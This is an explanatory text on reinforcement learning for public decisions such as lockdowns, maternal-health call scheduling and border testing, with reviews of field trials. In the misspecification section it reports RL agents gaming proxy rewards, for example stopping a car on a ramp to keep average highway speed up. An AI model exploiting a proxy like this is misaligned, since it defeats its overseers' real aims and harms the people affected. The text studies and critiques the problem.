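Off-policy evaluation, fitted models and simulators can't supply w, because each estimates the total of a reward function that someone has already chosen. The confidence interval around an estimate doesn't cover that choice either. Better predictions still help show when the choice matters. If B might cause from 130 to 190 deaths, the break-even value lies between 5 and 15, so an official who values a week at 2 deaths, or at 30, can decide without a more accurate simulator.

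### An exchange rate between lockdowns and deaths

Published formulas contain such rates, though readers may have to work them out. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that decides each week which of India's 640 districts to lock down. At the end of a simulated year, each district's score is

2 − (250,000 × deaths + 100,000 × infections) / population − days of lockdown / 364

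In an average district of 2 million people, a week of lockdown carries the same penalty as 0.15 deaths or 0.4 infections. One death therefore carries the same penalty as about six and a half weeks of lockdown for the whole district.

The formula also treats an infection as 40 percent as bad as a death. In the model, about 1.6 percent of infected people die, so there are about 62 infections for each death. If the formula counts everyone infected during the year, preventing one death along with those infections is worth about 169 weeks of lockdown, and the weight given to deaths hardly matters. The algorithm also learns from a weekly score, and the printed formula for that score divides the lockdown penalty by the population, which makes the penalty almost zero.

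It is unclear who could have authorised these numbers. The researchers worked at two technology companies, except for one who was an independent consultant. They wrote that none was an expert on communicable diseases, warned against using the results for public policy without context, and stressed that users can change every cost. A government could legitimately set the rate, since it answers to voters for both the deaths and the lockdowns. But a health department that ran the program with its default settings would adopt the researchers' rate, perhaps without noticing.

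### What happens when the formula leaves something out

Officials can rarely write down everything they care about, so the formula is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the real aim. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulators, covering traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained RL agents on each function, then scored the agents with a "true" reward that they had not used in training.

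Five of the nine proxies led to policies that did badly on the true reward. In four of those five, performance collapsed suddenly as the agent's neural network got larger. In one traffic task, for example, the aim was to shorten commutes but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but agents with large ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway moving and left the passengers stuck. A city that tested only a small network would have missed this problem.

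The epidemic simulator comes from Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020). In Pan's version, the agent raises, lowers or keeps one of five levels of restriction in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and the true reward counts health, economic and political costs. Leaving the political cost out of the reward used for training did harm, but giving too little weight to health did not. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see few signs of illness. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but scored badly on the true reward.

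A health ministry might well call that a success. It counts as a failure only because the political penalty is so large. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) give the formula in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Raising restrictions by one level when nobody is infected subtracts 10 points, the same as having the entire population critically ill for a day or keeping the strictest restrictions for 100 days. The political penalty falls to zero once 0.5 percent of people are infected, critically ill or dead.

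The insulin simulator shows even more clearly that researchers choose which reward counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the faulty proxy, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator but reversed the roles. In both papers, the policy trained on the proxy did badly on the reward that the paper treated as true.

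### Why a good proxy can stop working

An agency can't validate a proxy just by checking that it rises and falls with the true aim. Pan and colleagues found harm even where the two were clearly correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the correlation holds in the situations that current practice produces, but optimisation leads to different ones. With human drivers, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so an agency can't use their records to assess a policy that makes cars do so.

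Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in the epidemic simulator, again with a proxy that leaves out the political cost. The figures are medians of five training runs.

| Policy | True reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, standing in for current practice | −12.26 |
| Optimised for the proxy | −29.57 |
| Optimised for the proxy, with the most successful penalty for leaving familiar situations | −10.24 |
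| Optimised for the true reward | −2.65 |

The penalty in the third row is their remedy. In its basic form, the computer maximises

value under the proxy − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the mix of situations under the new policy departs from the mix under the starting policy, and λ is larger when the proxy is less closely correlated with the true reward. Suppose the correlation is 0.9, and the new policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation where the old one spent 1 percent. The proxy must then improve by about 0.39 standard deviations before the mathematics guarantees any real improvement. With a correlation of 0.5, it must improve by about 0.78.

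The penalty prevented the collapse but captured only about a fifth of the possible improvement. An agency would probably do somewhat worse, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength. Penalising unusual actions instead of unusual situations also prevented the collapse, but its best score was −12.20, hardly better than the starting policy's. Small changes in daily decisions can add up to a very different epidemic, so it is hard to find a penalty on actions that prevents harm and still leaves room for improvement.

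Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. For the epidemic, their best detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 88 percent of the time. Two other detectors scored 45 and 60 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The best epidemic detector scored only 57 percent on one of the traffic tasks, so an agency with a new problem wouldn't know which detector to trust.

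### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known proxy failure in real use involved a health-care algorithm that made predictions without using RL. US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, but places are limited. To help choose patients, many used a commercial algorithm that predicted each person's future health-care costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

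The cause was unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of extra help going to Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

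More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost measure would have passed the usual tests of validity, because it was reliable and well measured. The original study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. But the manufacturer then found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers worked on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

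The new target is still a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the purpose of such programmes as finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care. A patient with six chronic conditions may be sicker than one with two but gain less from a care manager's help.

### Showing officials the whole set of trade-offs

Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by computing many policies and letting officials pick one. A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Policies A and B could both be on it.

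Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, trained policies for Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. In a simulation of May 4 to the end of August 2020, each policy chose every week how much of normal work, school and leisure contact to allow. Belgian experts had used the simulator, a compartment model with ten age groups, to study ways out of the lockdown. The researchers plotted hospital admissions against lost social contacts for each learned policy and for 100 policies that kept restrictions constant. Some of the learned policies had over 20,000 fewer admissions than a constant policy with the same loss of contacts.

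Officials can see without a weight that the constant policies are worse, but they need one, at least implicitly, to choose among the rest. At the strict end of the range, people each lost more than a thousand social contacts over four months.

An easier way to build a menu of policies is to train one for each of several weights. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) does this for cities facing COVID-19, with the largest weight almost 3,000 times the smallest. Some simple rules based on case counts performed nearly as well as the learned policies, but the learned policies offered more options.

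Reymond and colleagues point out that fixed weights can miss part of the front. Suppose policy C leads to 135 deaths and 7 weeks of lockdown. Neither A nor B is better than C on both measures, and many officials might like the compromise. But C has a lower loss than A only if w is above 11.7, and a lower loss than B only if w is below 8.3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a search over weights would never find C.

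The agency also has to choose what the chart's axes measure. Lost contacts are a proxy for social harm that counts a missed funeral the same as a missed chat at work. Adding objectives can make the number of policies on the Pareto front grow exponentially, and people can't compare thousands of policies on a chart with six axes.

### Working out the formula from what people prefer

Many people who can't put a number on their priorities can say which of two outcomes they prefer. If an official chooses an outcome with one less week of lockdown but 10 more deaths, she has shown that she considers a week of lockdown at least as bad as 10 deaths.

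Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, infer a reward function from more general instructions. They worked with ARMMAN, the Indian charity that phones mothers who may stop listening to its health messages. Its algorithm earned one point for each mother who listened in a given week, and staff found that it gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The new method, WHIRL, works as follows:

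1. A manager sees who has been getting calls and gives an instruction, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers.
2. The computer rewrites ten weeks of past records to show calls that follow the instruction.
3. It searches for the rewards for each mother that would make those rewritten decisions most likely.
4. It simulates the resulting policy, and the manager approves it or gives a new instruction.

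In simulations based on 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week, WHIRL moved calls to high-risk mothers as instructed. The effects on listening were often small. For example, an instruction to favour less educated mothers gave them 25 percent more calls but raised their listening by only 0.4 percent. The paper reports no use of WHIRL in the live programme.

WHIRL does not settle whether the manager's instruction was right. The simulation in step 4 lets her reconsider it, but she judges the result by the same summary statistics that prompted it, and the mothers have no say. Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to have different priorities.

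Language models can also draft a reward function from a written description. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill asked Gemini 3 to do this for the epidemic simulator and two others. They measured how similarly the drafted and true formulas ranked 500 simulated histories, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. An extremely detailed description often worked no better than no description. In their own method, the model proposes a few measurable goals, and the method infers their weights from choices between pairs of imagined outcomes. With 2,000 choices generated from the true formula, it scored 0.73 on the epidemic task that includes the political penalty. When a language model made the choices from a very detailed description, the score was about 0.3.

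The low score may partly reflect the strange target. A description written to resemble an official's asked the policy to be "very hesitant" to tighten rules when infections are low. Few readers would take that to mean that tightening them then is as bad as having a whole city in critical condition.

A third approach keeps the formula officials have written and corrects it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction from people's preferences between outcomes under the optimised policy and outcomes under a trusted one. On Pan's simulators, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a formula from scratch. The method suits public agencies well because most have an existing policy to compare with.

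No officials took part in either set of experiments. The preferences came from a formula or a language model. This setup assumes that there is one consistent set of priorities to find. Suppose half of a ministry's advisers consider a week of lockdown as bad as 5 deaths and the other half consider it as bad as 15. Pooling their answers could give a figure of about 10 deaths, which none of the advisers chose.

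### Setting a limit, or asking the public

Officials often find it easier to set a limit on one outcome than to give it a weight relative to another. For example, Kompella and colleagues set out to minimise economic damage without overwhelming hospitals, a goal that doesn't require anyone to specify how many jobs a hospital bed is worth.

Setting a limit on deaths still means trading deaths against time in lockdown. If the ministry allows at most 150 deaths, it must choose A, but if it allows 160, it can choose B and avoid six weeks of lockdown. A limit of 150 also doesn't distinguish between a policy with 149 deaths and one with 20. Officials must also say how often a policy may break the limit, since few policies can be guaranteed to stay within it. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.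 In Kompella's own study, for example, the reward function was a weighted sum, and Reymond and colleagues note that the researchers tuned the weights by hand.

Another option is to ask the public, for example through a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. A rate chosen this way would have more legitimacy than a program's default. But an assembly would probably recommend something like "keep schools open as long as hospitals can cope", which someone would still have to turn into numbers. It would also need to meet before an outbreak, because infections can double several times while its members deliberate. For a 100-year forest plan, it would leave out most of the people affected, because they haven't been born yet.

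### Who gets the benefits

A policy that maximises total gains may ignore some people entirely, because the total is the same whoever receives them. Suppose a call raises one mother's chance of listening by 10 percentage points and another's by 9. If the agency can make only one call a week and these effects don't change, the policy that maximises the total calls the first mother every week and never calls the second.

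Something similar happened when Jain and colleagues tried to favour high-risk mothers by writing the rewards themselves. They set the same reward for a low-risk mother whether or not she listened, so that calling her would not increase the reward. The policy shifted calls to high-risk mothers, but 388 of the 597 had no chance of getting a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL's rewards. The researchers tested only one handwritten formula, and a better one might have spread the calls more evenly.

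An agency can guarantee everyone a minimum chance of service, give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, or maximise the result for the worst-off group. These aims can conflict. Suppose the agency can make 100 calls. Making them all to the most responsive group would persuade 20 more mothers to listen, while dividing them equally between two groups would persuade 15 more. Officials then have to decide whether equal treatment is worth having five fewer listeners.

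They also have to decide which groups to compare. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion. This protects the mothers' privacy, but it also means nobody can use its records to check whether a policy neglects a particular caste or religion.

### Harm that comes later

The discount factor determines how much future people count. With a factor of 0.96 a year, the destruction of a town in year 80 of a forest plan counts about 4 percent as much as the same loss today. Engineers sometimes choose a low factor simply because it makes learning easier, which is a poor reason to give future losses less weight.

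There are better reasons for discounting money than for discounting lives. A million dollars invested at 4 percent becomes about $2.2 million in 20 years, so a later cost is easier to meet, but a later death is not as clearly less bad. Yet if an agency counts lives equally at all dates while its money grows, it could keep finding reasons to postpone spending. If saving a life always costs $1 million, the agency could save one person now or invest the money and save two in 20 years. Waiting would save more people, and the same reasoning would favour waiting again in 20 years.

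The end of a simulation is an extreme form of discounting, because nothing after it counts. Some of Reymond's policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, and hospital admissions started to rise just as the simulation ended in August, so total admissions stayed low even though infections were already growing exponentially. Other policies without this flaw had similar admissions and losses of contact, so an official looking only at the chart couldn't have told them apart. The researchers could detect the flaw because they also tracked infections.

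An agency can reduce this problem by continuing the simulation for some months after the last decision, or by adding a penalty for each person still infected at the end. In the Indian study, Khadilkar and colleagues stopped the simulation after 52 weeks or when no infections remained, whichever came first. Their final score included infections but not what those infections might lead to the following year.

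### Rare disasters

The value of a policy is an average over possible outcomes, so it can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose a cautious fire policy costs $10 million every year. Another policy costs $5 million in 99 years out of 100 and $400 million in the other, when a town burns. The second policy averages $8.95 million a year, so an algorithm that minimises average cost will select it.

An agency that wants to avoid large losses in bad years can minimise the average cost of only the worst outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. In the worst 5 percent of years, the policy that is cheaper on average costs an average of $84 million, while the cautious one still costs $10 million. Someone has to choose the percentage, and a small one can justify spending a great deal to prevent very unlikely events.

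A large penalty for disaster has a similar effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill print formulas for the insulin simulator that subtract 10 trillion points if the patient dies. The formula based on treatment costs also subtracts 0.32 points for each unit of insulin, which is its approximate price in dollars. Raising the risk of death by one in a billion therefore lowers the expected score by the equivalent of $10,000, far more than a policy could save on insulin over the 20 days of a simulation.

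This makes survival an almost absolute priority but also makes the policy very hard to evaluate. If a policy kills one patient in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that all 1,000 patients in a simulation will survive and the policy will seem perfectly safe. A single death among them would lower its average score by 10 billion points.

Conditional value at risk has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Deschutes study simulated at least 50 centuries for each policy, and the worst 5 percent of 50 is only two or three centuries. To compare policies on their disasters, an agency would need to run many more simulations, or to simulate extreme weather more often than it occurs and give those runs less weight.

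## Field trials and systems that governments have used

ARMMAN, an Indian charity that phones mothers, has tested its learned call schedules in randomised trials since 2021. Its programme therefore has an unusually full record of what happened when a learned policy went into use.

### How SAHELI chooses whom to call

ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded health messages to mothers, and about 22 percent of them drop out within three months. The SAHELI system selects the mothers whom health workers will phone each week.

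SAHELI treats the choice as a *restless bandit* problem. It is "restless" because a mother's behaviour can change even if no one calls her. Each week she is either listening to the messages or not. For each of these two states, a model predicts her chance of listening the next week with a call and without one.

The most useful call is not always obvious. Take two mothers who have stopped listening, with invented probabilities. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 10 to 40 percent, and Meena's from 60 to 90 percent. Once either is listening, she has a 90 percent chance of continuing each week. Both calls have an immediate gain of 30 percentage points, but Meena would probably have come back soon anyway. The expected number of extra weeks of listening from one call is

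immediate gain / (1 − chance of continuing + chance of returning without a call)

which is 0.3 / (1 − 0.9 + 0.1) = 1.5 weeks for Asha and 0.3 / (1 − 0.9 + 0.6) ≈ 0.43 weeks for Meena.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers would take too much computation, so SAHELI gives each mother a priority score called the *Whittle index*. If the charity earned a bonus for each week it didn't call a mother, her index would be the smallest bonus that made calling and not calling equally attractive. Each week, staff call the mothers with the highest indexes.

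In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) built the first version from the records of 4,238 mothers. Few of those records included live calls, so the researchers pooled the mothers into 40 groups with similar listening patterns. A few groups still had too little data on calls, so the researchers filled in the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb. They therefore had the least evidence about the effect of a call, which they most needed to predict in order to schedule calls.

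### The first trial

Mate and colleagues then ran a trial in which they randomly split 23,003 mothers into three equal groups. One group received live calls chosen by the learned schedule. Another received the same number of calls in order of enrolment, a simple rotation that charities often use. ARMMAN made no such calls to the third group. All the mothers still received the recorded messages and could ask for a call.

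The trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Staff made about 225 calls a week in each of the two groups, enough to reach a fifth of the mothers. They did not know which group a mother was in.

Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers counted *engagement drops*. For each week, they subtracted the number of mothers listening that week from the number listening at the start, and added up the differences. A mother who stops listening in week 3 and never returns accounts for five drops.

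| Group | Engagement drops | Reduction compared with no calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,944 | | |
| Rotation | 1,843 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Learned schedule | 1,322 | 32.0% | 0.044 |

The learned schedule also had 28.3 percent fewer drops than the rotation (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues call this significant because they use a threshold of 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trial supports the claim that the learned schedule was better than no calls, but not the claim that it was better than the simple rotation.

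The benefit was small for the average mother, about one extra week of listening for every 12 mothers in the group. It looks better per call, since the learned schedule gained a week of listening for every 2.5 calls, compared with one for every 16 calls under the rotation.

In the first week, all calls under the learned schedule went to mothers who had stopped listening, while 36 percent of calls under the rotation went to mothers who were already listening. Of the non-listeners called that week, 31 percent were listening by week 7 under the learned schedule and 14 percent under the rotation. These percentages don't measure the effect of the calls, because different kinds of mothers were called under the two schedules and some would have started listening again without a call.

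### Training for decisions instead of predictions

Verma and colleagues describe a trial with 9,000 mothers that compared two ways of training the model. *Two-stage* training makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then calculates the indexes. *Decision-focused* training adjusts the model to maximise the value of the resulting schedule, estimated by off-policy evaluation on past records. The two methods can give different results because more accurate predictions about mothers who would never get a call don't improve the schedule.

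The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. The decision-focused schedule prevented 560 of these, just under a third, and the two-stage schedule prevented 181, about a tenth.

This result is encouraging for off-policy evaluation, because the method that optimised an off-policy estimate also did better in the field. But it is a single comparison between two schedules. The published results also don't show how the size of the gain compares with a forecast made beforehand, a comparison that was possible in the Swiss refugee trial.

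### Why trials of scarce services need special estimators

In the first ARMMAN trial, four-fifths of the mothers in the groups where calls were made never got one. The schedule had no effect on these mothers, but their listening still varied by chance, which made the difference between groups harder to measure.

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) reduce this noise by running the policy on the control group's data without making any calls. This identifies the mothers whom the policy would have called, and the researchers compare them with the mothers it did call. If each group has n mothers, a share α of them get calls, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the effect per call is roughly

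(σ/α) × √(2/n) when comparing whole groups

σ × √(2/(αn)) when comparing only the selected mothers

Suppose each group has 5,000 mothers, a fifth of them are called, and listening time has a standard deviation of 3 weeks. The two standard errors are then 0.30 and 0.13 weeks. The advantage grows as the share of mothers called shrinks. In simulations based on ARMMAN's data, the 95 percent intervals were about a third as wide as before and contained the true value 94 percent of the time.

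Limited capacity also violates the assumption in standard tests that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. When there are only 225 calls to give out, one mother gets a call only if another doesn't. Mate's group and Verma's had both acknowledged that nobody had shown their confidence intervals to be valid. Boehmer and colleagues proved that valid intervals are possible in large trials where the agency allocates the service once.

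*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, which swaps participants between groups in the analysis. If two mothers in different groups would each have gone without a call in either group, exchanging them changes nobody's calls. The schedules therefore did not cause the difference between their outcomes, and averaging over all such swaps removes it. Applied to the first trial, the method raised the estimated number of drops prevented by the learned schedule from 622 to 815. The method is more accurate on average, but nobody knows the true number, so the original figure could be closer in this case.

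Boehmer and colleagues also reanalysed the 9,000-mother trial. They could not establish that the two-stage schedule's calls had a positive average effect. For the decision-focused schedule, the lower end of the interval was around zero.

Part of the reason may be that 1,800 of the 3,000 mothers in each of these groups got a call, including many who were low priorities in the schedule. When the researchers looked only at mothers called in the first few weeks, the decision-focused calls had a clear benefit. This is good evidence that calling the highest-priority mothers helps, but the researchers chose the narrower comparison after the trial, and their proofs fully support only the first week's result.

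### From listening to health

Listening to more messages does not necessarily make a mother healthier, so Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (*Beyond Listenership*, 2025) ran a trial with 34,453 mothers. Half were eligible for calls under the decision-focused schedule. Interviewers who didn't know which group each mother was in later asked about her health knowledge and habits. The main results are based on mothers from the first two of the three enrolment periods.

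| Question | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, and so does Verma's account. The iron result misses the usual threshold. Of the 22 results for these mothers, only the other two fall below it, and about one would do so by chance if the calls had no effect. If the questions were also independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.008 would be about 16 percent. The researchers found no significant difference among mothers who enrolled in the third period. They suggest that those mothers were already listening more, so extra messages taught them less.

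The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. The researchers treat it as a measure of knowledge, but 99 percent of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight. An answer counted as correct if the weight was at least 2.5, presumably in kilograms, the usual cut-off for low birth weight, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would have scored zero. The difference may mean babies in one group were heavier, because of the calls or by chance.

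The two groups were also no longer fully comparable by the time of the survey. Of the mothers on the call list, the researchers included only the 77 percent who had answered the health worker's call. The control group had received no such call, so it included mothers who would have ignored one. Mothers who answer a health worker's call may also be more likely to take their tablets. The researchers matched mothers with similar Whittle indexes, but this doesn't remove differences in who answers the phone. An earlier study that included everyone on the call list had found no conclusive effect on health behaviour.

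This trial compared the learned schedule only with making no calls. Even if the improvements are real, calls to mothers chosen in some other way might have had the same effect on their health.

### How Eva allocated Greece's border tests

Greece reopened to tourists on July 1, 2020. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the country's early testing algorithm took account of the epidemic in the countries travellers had come from. The Eva system replaced it on August 6. During the peak season, Eva handled forms from about 42,000 households a day, but Greece could carry out only about 5,400 tests a day. About 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive.

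Each day, Eva worked as follows:

1. It grouped travellers by country, separating out regions where recent results suggested a higher risk.
2. It estimated the share of infected travellers in each group from the last 14 days of results.
3. It scored each group, giving higher scores to groups with more estimated infections or more uncertain estimates.
4. It assigned a test to the highest-scoring group, at the border point with the most tests left.
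5. It reduced that group's uncertainty as if the result had already come back, then returned to step 3 until the tests ran out.

The last step was necessary because laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results. Without it, the scores would have stayed the same all day and Eva would have kept testing the same group.

Small groups made the estimates unreliable. According to Eva's designers, Bastani and colleagues, simply dividing positives by tests gave less accurate estimates than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva instead used

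estimated share = (positives + a) / (tests + a + b)

where a and b come from the results for similar countries. With invented values of 0.4 and 199.6, a group with 1 positive in 50 tests gets an estimate of about 0.6 percent instead of 2 percent. A group with 40 positives in 2,000 tests gets 1.8 percent, because it has enough data of its own.

The designers also adjusted Eva so that every group with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days. If Eva had tested only the groups that seemed riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak. Five hundred tests is still a small number for this purpose, because if 0.5 percent of a group is infected, there is about an 8 percent chance that none of the 500 tests will be positive.

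These exploratory tests could look wasteful to officials. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva's reasoning to be easy to follow, as they explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. An official could see on a chart that a group's estimated risk was moderate but very uncertain, so its true risk might be much higher.

### Estimating Eva's advantage without a control group

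The designers used importance weighting to estimate how many infected travellers random testing would have found. Imagine an airport with 400 tests for 1,000 arrivals from country A and 1,000 from country B. Eva tests 350 people from A and finds 14 infections, and tests 50 from B and finds one. Random testing would cover 200 people from each country, so the estimate is

14 × 200/350 + 1 × 200/50 = 8 + 4 = 12

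Eva found 15 infections, 1.25 times the 12 estimated for random testing. But the one infected traveller from B counts four times in that estimate. If that traveller had tested negative, Eva would have found 14 infections, 1.75 times the revised estimate of 8. The evaluation was possible because of the exploratory tests, but there were too few of them for a precise result.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that random testing in August and September would have found 54.1 percent as many infections as Greece's Eva system, which means Eva found 1.85 times as many. The standard deviation was 8.7 percentage points, so one standard deviation either way gives a ratio of about 1.6 to 2.2. In October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. INFORMS rounds this to "twice as many" infections over the whole period.

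The estimate requires overlap between the travellers Eva tested and those random testing would have selected. Within each group at a given border point, the travellers Eva tested must also have been typical of the rest. This is plausible because Eva used no other personal information. The estimate also assumes that the same people would have travelled under random testing.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, who helped design Eva, call random testing a "weak benchmark" in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. They also compared Eva with rules that tested more people from countries with high reported cases, deaths or shares of positive tests. Eva's estimated advantage over these rules was a factor of 1.25 to 1.45 in the peak season, but only about 1.1 in October. The October figures are so uncertain that Eva may have had no advantage that month.

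Greece could have checked the main result directly by reserving 5 percent of its tests for randomly chosen travellers. At 2 infections per 1,000 travellers, 270 random tests a day would have found about 30 infections over the peak season, giving a standard error of about 18 percent. That is nearly as precise as the weighted estimate and needs fewer assumptions. If Eva was 1.85 times as effective as random testing, reserving these tests would have reduced the number of infections found by about 2 percent.

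These figures measure infections found at the border, not illnesses prevented in Greece. Eva's early warnings also led the government to require a negative test before arrival from some countries. The designers estimated that this requirement kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7 percent of those Eva caught. It also cut travel from the affected countries by about 39 percent, a drawback that the infection count does not include.

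### New York's fire companies

Half a century earlier, New York City used models to help decide which fire companies to close. Alarms had risen steeply during the 1960s, and the city brought in researchers from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. They used formulas and simulations, without machine learning, to predict how quickly engines would reach a fire.

One of their tools was a formula that Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum published in 1973:

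average distance to the nearest free company = k × √(A / (N − b))

A is the area, N is the number of companies, b is the average number already busy, and k depends on the street layout. Suppose k is 0.6 and an area of 9 square miles has ten companies, with one busy on average. The average distance is 0.6 miles, and closing a company raises it by 6 percent. When six companies are busy, the same closure raises the distance by 15 percent, from 0.9 to about 1.04 miles. A yearly average can therefore make a closure look harmless in a neighbourhood where many fires burn at once.

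In November 1972 the city disbanded six companies and moved others. It closed more in the following years, especially during its financial crisis in 1975. Some of the closures were in poor neighbourhoods with very high numbers of fires.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argued in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) that the closures allowed fires to destroy large areas of housing, drove residents out and helped disease to spread. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood criticised the travel-time data and the models' treatment of traffic. Flood also wrote that political influence protected fire companies in better-off neighbourhoods. If so, the city applied the models' recommendations selectively, and the results can't be blamed on the models alone.

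Defenders see the work as a sensible way to limit the harm from budget cuts that the city would have made anyway. Linda Green and Kolesar, in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004), present it as a success that influenced emergency services elsewhere. Kolesar had helped build the models, so their assessment is not independent. But fires were already increasing before 1972, and landlords were abandoning buildings in the same neighbourhoods.

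It is hard to say how much damage the closures caused. The neighbourhoods that lost fire companies differed from the rest of the city, and a comparison of fires before and after 1972 would mix the effect of the closures with a trend that had already begun. Testing the accuracy of the response-time models wouldn't measure the damage either. The researchers used response time as a proxy because they lacked good data linking it to deaths and property damage. A model could correctly predict when the first engine would arrive without accounting for the harm done when no others were free to follow.

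### Shadow running and staged rollout

Agencies can introduce a policy in ways that provide better evidence than New York had. In *shadow running*, a policy receives live data and makes recommendations, but officials carry on as before. This can reveal whether data arrive too late, the system crashes, or the policy recommends things crews can't do.

Shadow running also measures how often the policy disagrees with officials. If it disagrees on 8 percent of ambulance calls and adopting it wouldn't affect the others, it can't change the survival rate by more than 8 percentage points. However, shadow running can't determine which decision was better when they disagree. It is also less informative for a series of decisions, because each new situation follows from what the officials did. For example, if officials put out a fire that the policy would have let burn, shadow running can't show how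 the policy would have managed the forest afterward.

In a *staged rollout*, an agency uses the policy in a few places or on low-risk cases, then expands its use if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from obvious faults but is a weak test for rare disasters. Even after 300 fires without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 1 percent per fire, at 95 percent confidence. Agencies also tend to start where they expect success, so later results may be worse.

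### Randomising the order of introduction

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, all districts start under the old policy and switch to the new one in stages, in random order. Researchers in The Gambia used this design in the 1980s to introduce a hepatitis B vaccine, which vaccination teams began giving one after another over about four years.

The design separates the policy's effect from changes that affect every district. Suppose average ambulance response times, in minutes, are as follows, with the new policy in bold:

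| District | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | **8** | **7** |
| South | 12 | 11 | **9** |

North improves by two minutes in the year it switches, while South improves by one minute without switching, so the policy's estimated effect is a one-minute reduction. The same calculation also gives a one-minute reduction when South switches in year 3. A real trial needs many more districts, because with only two, a new hospital or a road closure could produce the same pattern.

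A large number of cases doesn't make up for having few districts. If cases in the same district tend to have similar results, the amount of information shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per district and ρ (rho) measures their similarity, from 0 to 1. This version of the formula is for a trial in which each district keeps one policy throughout. With nine fire regions, 500 fires in each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 26, so 4,500 fires carry as much information as about 173 independent ones.

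A stepped-wedge trial suits an agency that intends to adopt a policy everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. It works poorly if the effects take longer to appear than the gap between switches, or if they spread to districts that haven't switched. The options therefore differ greatly between the decisions discussed so far:

| Decision | Shadow running | Staged rollout | Randomised comparison |
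|---|---|---|---|
| Which mothers to call | Easy | Easy | Randomise individual mothers |
| Which travellers to test | Easy, but untested travellers have no results | One border point at a time | Reserve some tests for random selection |
| Where ambulances wait | Easy | One district at a time | Alternate weeks or use a stepped wedge |
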